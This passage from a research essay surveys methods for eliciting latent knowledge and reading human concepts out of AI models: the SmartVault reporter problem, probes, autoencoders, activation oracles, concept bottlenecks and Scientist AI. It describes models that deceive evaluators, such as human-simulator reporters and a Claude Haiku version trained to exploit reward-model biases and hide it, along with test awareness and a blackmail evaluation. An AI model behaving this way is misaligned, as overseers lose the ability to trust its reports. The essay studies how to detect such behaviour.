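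These theorems don't imply that a highly rewarded model must become hard to read, because this measure of drift also counts being right more often than people are. Suppose a question needs only a one-word answer, and people get it right 90% of the time. A model that gives the wrong answer once in a million tries has a drift of about 1.5 bits. At once in a trillion, the drift is about 3.5 bits, and it grows without limit as the model approaches perfection, even though every answer is a plain English word.

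Their experiments are more directly relevant to reading. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, using either rewards or worked examples. Then they cut each model's reasoning short at various points and asked three other language models to guess its answer from what remained. In Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned from rewards was harder to follow than reasoning learned from examples, even between versions with similar accuracy. In Qwen, there was almost no difference.

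Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already do much of the task. By their count, it produced a correct answer 61% of the time before training and 79% afterwards, so it mostly had to learn when to stop writing. Llama went from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, which required more new behaviour. If this is right, models will drift most on problems that are new to them, where people most need to follow the reasoning. But three models are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause, and the readers were small language models rather than people.

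Separate training runs also diverged. Llama models trained with rewards were worse at following one another's reasoning than Llama models trained on examples, and the same was true of Gemma models. A second model trained the same way may therefore be poor at interpreting the first model's reasoning.

A model may invent a phrase for an ordinary idea, so strange language doesn't necessarily mean strange concepts. It may also use ordinary words with altered meanings. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which could be a shift in meaning or just a mistake. They measured only written reasoning, so their results don't show whether the concepts inside the models had changed.

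There is some evidence that further training can change how a model internally represents a concept it learned from human text, although this evidence comes from training on examples instead of rewards. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In Llama 3.3 70B, this training moved false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities 0.28 of the way towards "true", compared with 0.05 when the model played a historical figure. The direction that separates true from false statements also rotated by about 55 degrees. The model still gave misaligned answers to only 6% of test questions, so its ordinary behaviour would have been a poor guide to how much had changed internally.

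However, Liu and colleagues' word contrasts were still readable in the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose reasoning ability comes originally from reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that human concepts persist through reinforcement learning, because some models in the family were only trained to imitate R1's reasoning, and because grammar is probably one of the last things reinforcement learning would remove.

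### Reasoning without words

A model can also reason without writing anything. Normally, a language model turns its final internal state into a word and then reads that word back in. A latent reasoning model instead feeds the internal state back as its next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two examples. Coconut gradually replaces written steps with internal states during training, and CODI learns to compress written reasoning into internal states.

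Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether people could still read a model's reasoning steps when the model didn't write them out. They identified the words or numbers each internal state would most likely have produced as text. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. The model's internal states gave 30, then 40, then 70, the same steps a person would write down. Where the models needed their internal steps, the researchers could find a complete expected solution in 65–93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and less often in wrong answers.

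When Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed the models' internal steps, the models gave almost the same answers on two sets of logic puzzles. Any pattern found in those steps would have been weak evidence of how the models solved the puzzles. Finding the expected numbers in the internal states also doesn't prove that the answer depended on them, so the researchers changed the numbers in the question and checked whether the internal states changed to match. With this method, they could confirm a line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

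Results also depend on the decoder. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports that reading internal states as single words recovers only fragments of the reasoning. A purpose-built decoder in the paper's own model recovered every intermediate result in the right order on about half of the questions.

The steps in Coconut and CODI are probably readable largely because both models learned from solutions that people could read. A model that learned to reason internally from rewards alone would have no such solutions to copy, though it would normally start as a language model trained on human text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recognise the steps partly because arithmetic problems have standard solutions. There is no agreed list of intermediate results to look for when a model judges whether a patient consented.

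## Reading human concepts out of a trained model

An overseer who has no list of intermediate results to look for would rather ask directly whether a plan leaves the diamond in the vault. This requires a reporter, a component trained to answer people's questions from the predictor's internal states.

### Two reporters with the same score

In the simplest proposal that Christiano and colleagues consider, a weak AI system operates the SmartVault, so any tampering is obvious. People watch the footage and answer questions about it, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly about plans that nobody can follow.

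At least two reporters would learn these answers perfectly. A direct translator takes what the predictor has inferred about the situation and converts it into human concepts. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them. Let *s*′ be a situation described in the predictor's variables, *s* a situation described in a person's, and *c* the translation from one to the other. If *A* turns a probability distribution over situations into an answer to question *q*, then:

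direct translator = *A*(*q*, *c*(*P*<sub>predictor</sub>(*s*′ | footage, actions)))

human simulator = *A*(*q*, *P*<sub>person</sub>(*s* | footage, actions))

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever a person can tell from the footage what happened. They disagree when a plan produces misleading footage, and the training data contains no such plans. Mistakes in the training answers would favor the human simulator. If the footage misled people in 100 of 10,000 clips, the direct translator would contradict 100 of the training answers and the human simulator would contradict none.

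Better-informed labellers would help only up to a point. Suppose one person tampers with the vault while another watches, and the one who tampered supplies the answers. The camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The tamperer exploits one, and the observer thinks to check only three others and notices nothing, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets it right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows. AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but they would close the gap between people and the predictor only if they could feasibly teach everything the predictor knows.

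### Penalising the wrong reporter

If the answers can't separate the two reporters, the way they compute them might. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = error on the labelled questions + penalty

Both reporters make the same errors on the labelled questions, so training should favour the one with the lower penalty. For each penalty it considers, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a situation in which training could favour the human simulator.

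The first proposal was to penalise long descriptions, which should favour a direct translator over a human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, plus a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. A direct translator needs only the definitions of human concepts in the predictor's variables, and very few of those if it answers a single question.

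However, the simulator's length depends only on people, while the translator's also depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor represents solid bodies, a translator that counts the people in a room must specify which bodies are people. If it represents molecules, the translator must also specify which arrangements of molecules form a body. Atoms or fields would add further steps. Suppose, for illustration, that simulating a person takes a billion bits and each step of translation takes 300 million. The translator is then shorter than the simulator if it needs three steps (900 million bits) but longer if it needs four (1.2 billion).

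A larger predictor doesn't always need a longer translation. If it has a variable for every point in space, the same few lines of code will find the diamond among a million points or a trillion. The translation gets longer when the predictor's concepts are further from ours. The finite complexity of the world limits this growth, but Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating from existing networks is already quite complex.

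A penalty on computation time could favor a translator, which looks up what the predictor has already inferred, over a human simulator, which has to infer the whole situation from the footage before it can answer anything. But looking through 10<sup>13</sup> variables could take longer than imitating a person, and a larger predictor would lengthen the search but not the imitation. This counterexample works only if the training questions are easy for the simulator. Some inferences, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, are practically impossible, but the predictor couldn't make them either, so they would give the translator no advantage. The best dataset would contain questions that are hard to answer from the footage but that the predictor has already answered to make its predictions. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset exists, and thought this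 penalty more promising than the one on complexity.

Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. In the example of the thief whose painted screen later rips, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, but the simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the screen rips, because that determines what a person will believe. The penalty therefore counts all the computation the predictor used to produce whatever the reporter reads, as well as the reporter's own.

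A more careful thief defeats this approach by first rigging the camera so that nobody could ever notice a theft, then stealing the diamond only if the rigging works. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although he hasn't taken it yet. A reporter can therefore finish before the translator if it answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so.

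A direct translator is also specific to one predictor. For example, it might test whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce nonsense with a predictor that used those variables differently. A simulator uses only the footage and actions, so it works with many predictors, and training could penalise it for that. But it could avoid the penalty by first checking which predictor it is paired with and producing nonsense for all but one. This check adds little to the simulator if the predictor is huge but simple to describe, as a simulation of atoms would be.

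The remaining proposal is to compare answers across plans. If two plans have almost identical actions and footage, but the tampering is just visible in one and just invisible in the other, a simulator reports tampering only in the first, which should look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, it would have to keep its answers consistent across a vast number of plans without knowing which ones people will compare, and telling the truth might take the least computation. The counterexample is a reporter that learns to pass whatever checks people can apply. The computation it needs depends mainly on how people think, so with a large enough predictor it might again need less than translation. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight".

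Nearly all of these counterexamples depend on a predictor so large or alien that translation is harder than imitating a person. None of them is evidence about which reporter gradient descent would find in an actual network. Christiano put the chance that some method works in every case at perhaps 50%.

### What a guaranteed reporter would imply

There is also a general argument for doubting that any method could come with a guarantee. Suppose people label a small, narrow set of cases without error, and a method turns the labels into a reporter that never gives a false "yes", though it may give a false "no". Suppose the reporter also gives a correct "yes" in at least one case outside the labelled set. People could add the new "yes" cases to the set, train another predictor and reporter, and repeat. The labels would stay free of errors because no reporter in the series gives a false "yes".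 If some new case is always within reach, the process can stop only when there are no "yes" cases left to add.

That seems too much to learn from a few labels, because how a concept extends to strange cases depends on what people want it for. Suppose a surgical plan would turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would look sound, but the dog could not digest any food on Earth and would starve. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could label thousands of dogs as healthy, and those labels would not show how to judge this one. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. A reporter with the guarantee must treat the dog and the diamond differently, and it is unclear how it could learn this from plain answers to factual questions.

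Repetition can't create information, so a learner that had drawn every justified conclusion from the original labels would gain nothing from labels it produced itself. But real learners don't draw every justified conclusion, and the repeated rounds might be how they reach the conclusions they missed. How much information the original labels contain remains an open question.

Other replies reject the guarantees. A real reporter always has some chance of being wrong, and its errors accumulate. If each new label independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 labels are all correct is only about 37%. A reporter could also satisfy the second guarantee trivially. If the task were to sort essays by topic, each round might add only essays with one more blank space at the end, so the process would never reach a difficult essay.

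A reporter could also refuse to answer unclear cases, which may be enough if the overseer needs only some plans that definitely keep the diamond safe. But the reporter would then have to classify a mirrored dog as an unclear case and a dog that has been turned round as a clear one.

The argument shows that any guarantee has to rest on an assumption about the predictor, because the labels alone can't provide that guarantee. It doesn't prove impossibility, and it leaves out what the predictor has learned from far more data than the few labels. If the predictor can forecast that the mirror-image dog will starve, and the labels include ordinary starving dogs, a reporter could connect the two.

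### Searching for truth without labels

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without human answers in a method called contrast-consistent search. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded a language model's activations for both versions. They subtracted the average activation of each group, so that a probe couldn't simply detect which word came last. Then they trained a linear probe to give the versions probabilities of being true, *p*<sub>+</sub> and *p*<sub>−</sub>, without telling it which was right. Training minimised:

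loss = [*p*<sub>+</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>−</sub>)]² + [min(*p*<sub>+</sub>, *p*<sub>−</sub>)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when one of them is 0, so it penalizes a probe that assigns 50% to everything. The truth values of a statement and its negation meet both conditions, so the probe might find the model's representation of truth. On average, the probe's answers were somewhat more accurate than the model's own.

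Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that a probe can also achieve a perfect score by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let *h* be 1 if a question mentions a bank and 0 if it doesn't, and set *p*<sub>+</sub> = *h* and *p*<sub>−</sub> = 1 − *h*. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probe only detects whether the question mentions a bank. In experiments, they added an irrelevant word to each text at random, and the probe could end up detecting that word. When the text included a character's opinion, the probe could detect that opinion instead of the truth. A human simulator's answers are consistent in the same way, so a low loss is no evidence against it.

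Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues then built models whose answers can differ from what they represent internally. These "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make systematic errors when it contains Bob. Probes trained on easy Alice prompts usually recovered the right answers to harder Bob prompts, especially from the middle layers.

The probes generalised from easy questions to hard ones and didn't just reproduce the model's output, which is encouraging for direct translation. But the researchers also knew the answers to the hard questions, and they had trained the models to make the errors. When a probe did badly, its score alone couldn't show whether the model lacked the answer or represented it in another form.

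### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which MacMillan and Ouellette used to find a cyclone feature in GraphCast, also learn without human answers. If one of their features represented the diamond's presence, an overseer could find that feature without training a reporter.

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested whether these features make concepts easier to detect by comparing probes that read the features with probes that read the activations directly. The tests included tasks with few examples or unreliable labels, where a good list of concepts should help most. The features gave no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result that year for detecting harmful requests, with simple linear probes performing better than feature-based ones on unfamiliar examples.

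Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points and found that, for a large autoencoder, only a minority of the features recurred across runs. Patrick Leask and colleagues showed that a feature can often be split into parts, as when one for Albert Einstein split into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". So there seems to be no single list of features in which a missing concept would be easy to notice.

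Naming the features is also difficult, because people name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The features for "the diamond is there" and "the diamond appears to be there" would be active on the same clips, except those showing a successful deception, which people would misread. The autoencoder may have learned the right feature without human labels, but the labelling problem returns when somebody has to choose that feature from the list.

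### Asking a second model

Another approach uses a language model to interpret activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations from the originals. Each question contains placeholder symbols, and the method adds one activation to the trained copy's internal state at each placeholder. About a million training examples included questions about instructions the original model had received, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after an activation.

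The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal states. In another test, they trained models on biographies of invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered questions about that person correctly about 14% of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did 35% of the time. An oracle can therefore report information that is not in the text. But it often guesses wrong, and it gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

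According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. Even a correct answer may therefore come from the reconstructed text rather than from the model's concepts. In the SmartVault, an oracle that did this would recover the footage from the predictor's state and report what the footage suggests, which would make it a human simulator.

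An oracle can also miss a concept that is present in the model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained new oracles on activations from models that each kept one secret word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94% of tests. Oracles trained on models with other secret words named it in 71%, and oracles trained on models with the same word in only 35%. Yet probes could still read the word from the internal states of oracles that failed to name it. Perhaps these oracles didn't learn to report the word because it was present in all their training data, so they had no examples without it to compare. An overseer who relied on their answers would have wrongly concluded that the concept was missing.

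### Descriptions that must be good enough to rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models in which one turns an activation into a short text and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards the first model for texts that allow an accurate reconstruction. The score is:

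variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective has an advantage over training a reporter on human answers. If a hidden theft changes the predictor's activations, a text that mentions the theft should allow a better reconstruction than one that repeats what a viewer would believe. But the reward depends on how much the fact changes the activation, regardless of how much it matters to people. If the theft accounts for 0.1% of the variation, leaving it out only lowers the score from 0.700 to 0.699.

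The texts are readable mainly because both models first train on summaries that Claude wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a behaviour that somebody planted in it.

They tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Its training documents included an invented study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents that could read the natural language autoencoder's descriptions were able to identify this aim without access to the training data, which shows that the idea connecting the biases was in the model. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found features for particular biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the connecting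 idea. The descriptions from a natural language autoencoder trained on a later layer also included only particular biases.

Models sometimes appear to recognise that they are being tested, but there is no record of a model's beliefs to check the descriptions against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the descriptions changed in the expected direction. Descriptions mentioned a test more often in evaluations than in real use, more often when the researchers pushed the activations towards "this is a test", and generally less often when they made the prompts more realistic. In 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions revealed this awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never expressed it in writing. However, in an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions revealed it less often than the model's own writing did,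 apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 positions in each long response.

This kind of check requires people to know what should make an answer more or less likely, even if they don't know whether it is true. People know that a realistic prompt looks less like a test. But if they can't follow how a plan would remove the diamond, they don't know which changes to the plan would make the theft more likely, so they can't tell whether the descriptions are changing as they should.

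The descriptions also contain invented details. For example, given an activation from a text on Korean history, the system might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes or recurred at neighbouring positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased under the standard method. They reduced this increase by changing what the descriptions had to distinguish. Both studies checked claims against the text the model had read, which can't establish whether a claim about the model's beliefs is true.

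Natural language autoencoders at least do more than rewrite the text a model receives. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which three models, each with a different secret word, received the same text. The descriptions of their activations gave three different answers.

### Absent, unrewarded or not yet learned

Rerunning the model can provide answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion of its internals. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to find unexpected behaviour and test its causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. When an agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

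The researchers then asked another AI agent to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools tested (activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders) improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide something, so success in those tests may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. This kind of experiment also would not settle whether the diamond is in the SmartVault, because changing a plan and rerunning the predictor shows how the forecast footage would change, and that footage may look the same whether or not the diamond is there.

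Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closest to distinguishing a concept the model lacks from one the search failed to find. They used texts for which they knew the author's age group or native language, or the historical period. They asked the language model Qwen3-8B about these facts using 32 wordings, giving it either the text or descriptions of its own activations on that text. For almost every wording, it did better with the descriptions. Its activations therefore held information that it couldn't report when asked directly.

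A description might still leave something out because the information isn't in the activation, because training doesn't reward mentioning it, or because the system hasn't learned to mention it yet. Each of these would affect the scores differently as training continues. Scores for secret words kept improving for most of training, which suggests that the system was still learning. Scores for historical period rose early and then fell while reconstruction kept improving, which is consistent with the descriptions dropping the period in favor of details that training rewarded more. Scores for the author's age stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, and feeding the system activations from more layers and positions didn't help.

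The text may contain little information about age. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was also far worse at inferring age from the text than at inferring period or language. This is reasonable evidence that the information is absent, because Opus doesn't depend on Qwen's activations, but it isn't conclusive, since both methods could have missed the same clue. Bazzani and Mossing could also plot these scores only because they already knew the authors' ages, and no such scores could be calculated for a theft that nobody understands, because the correct answer would be unknown.

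## Training models so that human concepts can be recovered

Inspecting a trained network can only reveal what its training produced. Engineers can also change the training so that the predictor is more likely to keep the concepts people need and store them where people can find them. The most direct way is to make those concepts useful for prediction.

### More sensors, tests and labels

Tracking whether a diamond has been swapped barely reduces a predictor's loss when swaps and tests are both rare. If engineers staged swaps in half of all episodes and tested the stone every time, failing to track swaps would increase the loss by 1 bit per episode instead of about 0.0001. Training would then strongly reward tracking the stone, at least through the kinds of swap that engineers know how to stage.

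Extra sensors also make deception harder. A thief with a 10% chance of fooling each of three independent sensors has only a 0.1% chance of fooling all three. But the sensors are not independent if their readings pass through the same computer, because a thief who hacks that computer can fake all three readings.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into short computer programs. Each vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then check the greatest shine and the greatest hardness among the items in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock of equal hardness, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report shine and description.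 All three measurements therefore still indicate a diamond.

Roger and colleagues start with a language model that predicts these measurements accurately, including the false ones, and try to turn it into a detector for the diamond. They have 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, a tenth of which are unlabeled successful deceptions. A detector trained on the trusted programs may learn to predict whether all the measurements will be positive instead of whether the diamond is there, because the two always agree in those programs. They found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but left much room for improvement. The diamond task was easy for a model trained on the true answers, so the main difficulty was the lack of labels for the deceptions.

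This difficulty would remain even with perfect labels for the cases people understand. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every system that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, an honest system and one that simulates the evaluator both get perfect scores, and a training method that favors neither may produce either.

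The second result shows that a risk exists, though not how likely it is. It also assumes that people and the system use the same variables, so a human simulator can arise even without an ontology mismatch. But the theorem does not rule out methods that favour one perfect scorer over another, for example by examining how each scorer computes its answers.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on labels of varying quality and telling it how good the oversight behind each label was. People would then ask the trained model for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. If careless evaluators missed some swaps that careful ones caught, the model could learn how better oversight changes the labels. However, the labels can't be used to check whether the model extrapolates correctly from the best evaluator in the data to an ideal one.

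### Predictions that pass through named concepts

In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models, which first estimate concepts that people have labelled and then make a prediction from those estimates alone. To identify a bird, for example, the model might estimate the colour of its wings and the shape of its beak. A person can read these estimates, correct a wrong one and see how the prediction changes. A SmartVault predictor built this way would estimate facts such as whether the diamond is on its stand and whether the door is open, then forecast the footage from those estimates.

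The weakness of this design is leakage, in which the estimates carry information that the concepts don't. Suppose a model has to tell crows from blackbirds and its only concept is "black feathers", which is true of both. If it estimates the probability of black feathers as 0.97 for crows and 0.99 for blackbirds, its second stage can use the difference to identify every bird, while a person reading either estimate learns only that the bird has black feathers. In the vault, the estimate for "the diamond is there" could likewise be 0.97 after a theft and 0.99 otherwise.

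*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage using mutual information. If *C*<sub>*i*</sub> is the true value of a concept, *Ĉ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's representation of it and *Y* is the thing to predict, the concept leaks when:

*I*(*Ĉ*<sub>*i*</sub>; *Y*) > *I*(*C*<sub>*i*</sub>; *Y*)

If crows and blackbirds are equally common, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead measures leakage as how much more accurate a model is than the best possible predictor that sees only the true concepts. In this example, the model is 100% accurate and that predictor is 50% accurate. The paper also warns that correcting a leaky model's concept values can make its predictions worse. If someone sets "black feathers" to exactly 1, the value is correct, but the change erases the digit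 the model was using to tell the two birds apart.

High accuracy is poor evidence that a model uses its concepts as people understand them. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows that even random "concepts" can preserve the information needed to classify images if there are roughly as many of them as there are numbers in the network's summary of an image. The paper proposes arranging concepts in a tree of decisions, each using only its own concepts. Random concepts would then preserve the same information only if every decision had that many.

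Engineers can also block leakage by rounding each estimate to yes or no, which removes the extra digits. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised version of the information bottleneck, a more general remedy that favours representations containing all the information about a concept and nothing else.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a model that passes two tests for leakage. One test shuffles the concepts, which should reduce the model's accuracy to chance. The other replaces the model's concept estimates with the true values, which should not lower accuracy if the model relies on what the concepts mean. A rival design that uses no human labels leaked strongly, because its second stage could get the answer from continuous concept scores.

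A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one scored 0.0017, against 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck. The lower-scoring design had so little leakage because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts.

Even without leakage, the concept layer is no more reliable than its labels. If the labels record only how the vault looks to people, the bottleneck still guarantees that the prediction depends on a variable named after the right concept, but that variable may represent the vault's appearance instead.

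### Matching people's judgments of similarity

Labels cover one concept at a time, but training can also reshape the whole representation so that things people consider similar are close together. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did this for vision models, using a collection of 4.7 million human judgments. The judgments came from 12,340 participants, who saw pictures of three objects at a time and chose the odd one out.

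A network makes the same choice by finding which two pictures it represents most similarly. If *S*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the similarity between pictures *i* and *j*, the probability that it pairs them and leaves out *k* is:

exp(*S*<sub>*ij*</sub>) / [exp(*S*<sub>*ij*</sub>) + exp(*S*<sub>*ik*</sub>) + exp(*S*<sub>*jk*</sub>)]

The researchers adjusted one large model with a linear map so that these probabilities matched people's choices, including how uncertain people were. The adjusted model agreed with people 61.7% of the time. Because people disagree with one another, no model could exceed about 66.7%. The researchers then used the adjusted model as a teacher, collecting its judgments on 10 million sets of three photographs and training other vision models to reproduce them.

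The models improved most on judgments about broad categories, such as whether a lizard belongs with a fish or a fern. Before this training, they agreed with people on 36–57% of such choices, where guessing would give 33%. Afterwards they agreed on 66–69%, which is more than the 62% agreement between individual people because the test compares models with the majority answer. For fine distinctions within a category, agreement rose from 46–63% to 59–63%. One standard model had placed lizards near some plants because of their texture and background, but after training it placed them near other animals.

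Training on text was not enough to produce this structure. Two of Google's 2025 Gemini models, trained on both text and images, did about as well as the better vision models did before their extra training, and clearly worse than those vision models did after it.

The method could do harm in the SmartVault case. Someone who sees a real diamond, a perfect fake and a coin will choose the coin as the odd one out, so training on that choice rewards a network for representing the two stones as alike. The method also penalises changes to the teacher that would disturb which images are closest to each other, so an existing distinction between the stones might survive, but the human judgments would not create one.

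Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their models ignore context, that similarity judgments may vary between people and cultures, and that human judgment has flaws that engineers may not want to copy. Ignoring context is a serious limitation for a concept like consent, because pictures of two patients nodding can look the same even though someone has threatened one of them.

### Latent variables written as sentences

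Normally, a latent variable's meaning depends entirely on its role in the model. Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio proposes naming each one in ordinary language, so that people can ask about variables nobody has observed. This is part of his design for a "Scientist AI", which his nonprofit LawZero is developing.

A model that imitates text learns how likely people are to write a sentence, but a user usually wants to know whether the sentence is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates this with the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". LawZero therefore plans to rewrite the training data. As LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains, measurements, the outputs of computer code and proven theorems become factual statements. Everything else becomes a record that a certain source said something at a certain time.

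*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model would learn from these records. A neural network, the Predictor, gives the probability that a statement *y* is true in a context *x*. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other statements that might help to explain *y*. Whenever the data record that somebody made a claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself as a possible explanation. For example, to explain why a guard wrote "the diamond is safe", the Predictor must assign a probability to the diamond being safe, as well as to other explanations, such as a thief having bribed the guard.

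The Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over a latent statement *z*:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*z* | *x*) *Q*(*y* | *x*, *z*) + *Q*(not *z* | *x*) *Q*(*y* | *x*, not *z*)

Let *y* be "the scale will show the diamond's weight tomorrow" and *z* be "the diamond is on the scale". If *z* has a probability of 90%, and *y* has a probability of 99% if *z* is true and 20% if *z* is false, the weighted average for *y* is 91.1%. Training would penalise a Predictor that directly gave *y* a probability of, say, 60%. Language models aren't automatically consistent in this way. According to *Latent Coherence* (2026), earlier studies found that their probabilities break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 100%.

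But consistency doesn't determine what *z* means. A Predictor might treat "the diamond is on the scale" as meaning "a person would believe the diamond is on the scale" and still give consistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues answer that the same words recur in measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims from many sources. A single factual meaning should explain all of these more briefly than a separate account of each speaker, and a hidden second meaning would make the model more complicated.

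This argument is good where measurements often expose people's mistakes. For instance, if the scale actually weighs the stone, a Predictor that confuses appearance with fact will mispredict the scale's reading. The argument is weaker where everyone makes the same mistake and no measurement in the data reveals it, because "informed people accept this" would then explain the records about as well as "this is true".

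Bengio and colleagues say engineers must test the assumption that statements have their intended meaning, for example by comparing answers to "*x* is true" and "someone said *x*". In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that drifting meanings could prove to be a hard part of the plan and that he could not completely rule them out.

The design comes with a guarantee about overconfidence. The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and the model's starting assumptions. Bengio and colleagues show that, as training continues, cases where the Predictor is overconfident become vanishingly rare, such as being over 95% sure of something to which the posterior gives less than 90%. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior. The posterior could also be wrong,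 for instance if engineers had recorded a tampered sensor's reading as fact.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe explanations in language as a bottleneck through which predictions must pass. But the Scientist AI's Predictor is a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that its hidden layers could contain beliefs that no statement expresses. They write that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

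### What interventions can settle

The methods described so far depend on words or human judgments to give variables their meaning. Identifiability theory describes when the data and some stated assumptions are enough to determine a model's latent variables.

Passive observation often isn't enough to recover human concepts. Suppose two sensors each record a different mixture of the weight on the diamond's stand and the temperature of the room. The two quantities are independent, and after rescaling, each follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. A model could explain the readings equally well with these two variables or with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The second pair has these same properties, so no number of passive readings can show which description is right.

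Now suppose an engineer varies the weight more, so that its variance rises to 4. Only one variable has changed if we describe the data by weight and temperature, but if we use their sum and difference, both variances have risen to 2.5 and the variables have become correlated, with a correlation of 0.6. Anyone who knows that the engineer changed just one thing can reject the second description.

*General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) proves a much more general result. Apart from technical conditions, it requires that:

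1. The observations determine the latent variables, so that some function could recover the variables from the readings.
2. Each intervention acts on one latent variable, cutting it off from its usual causes and giving it a new distribution.
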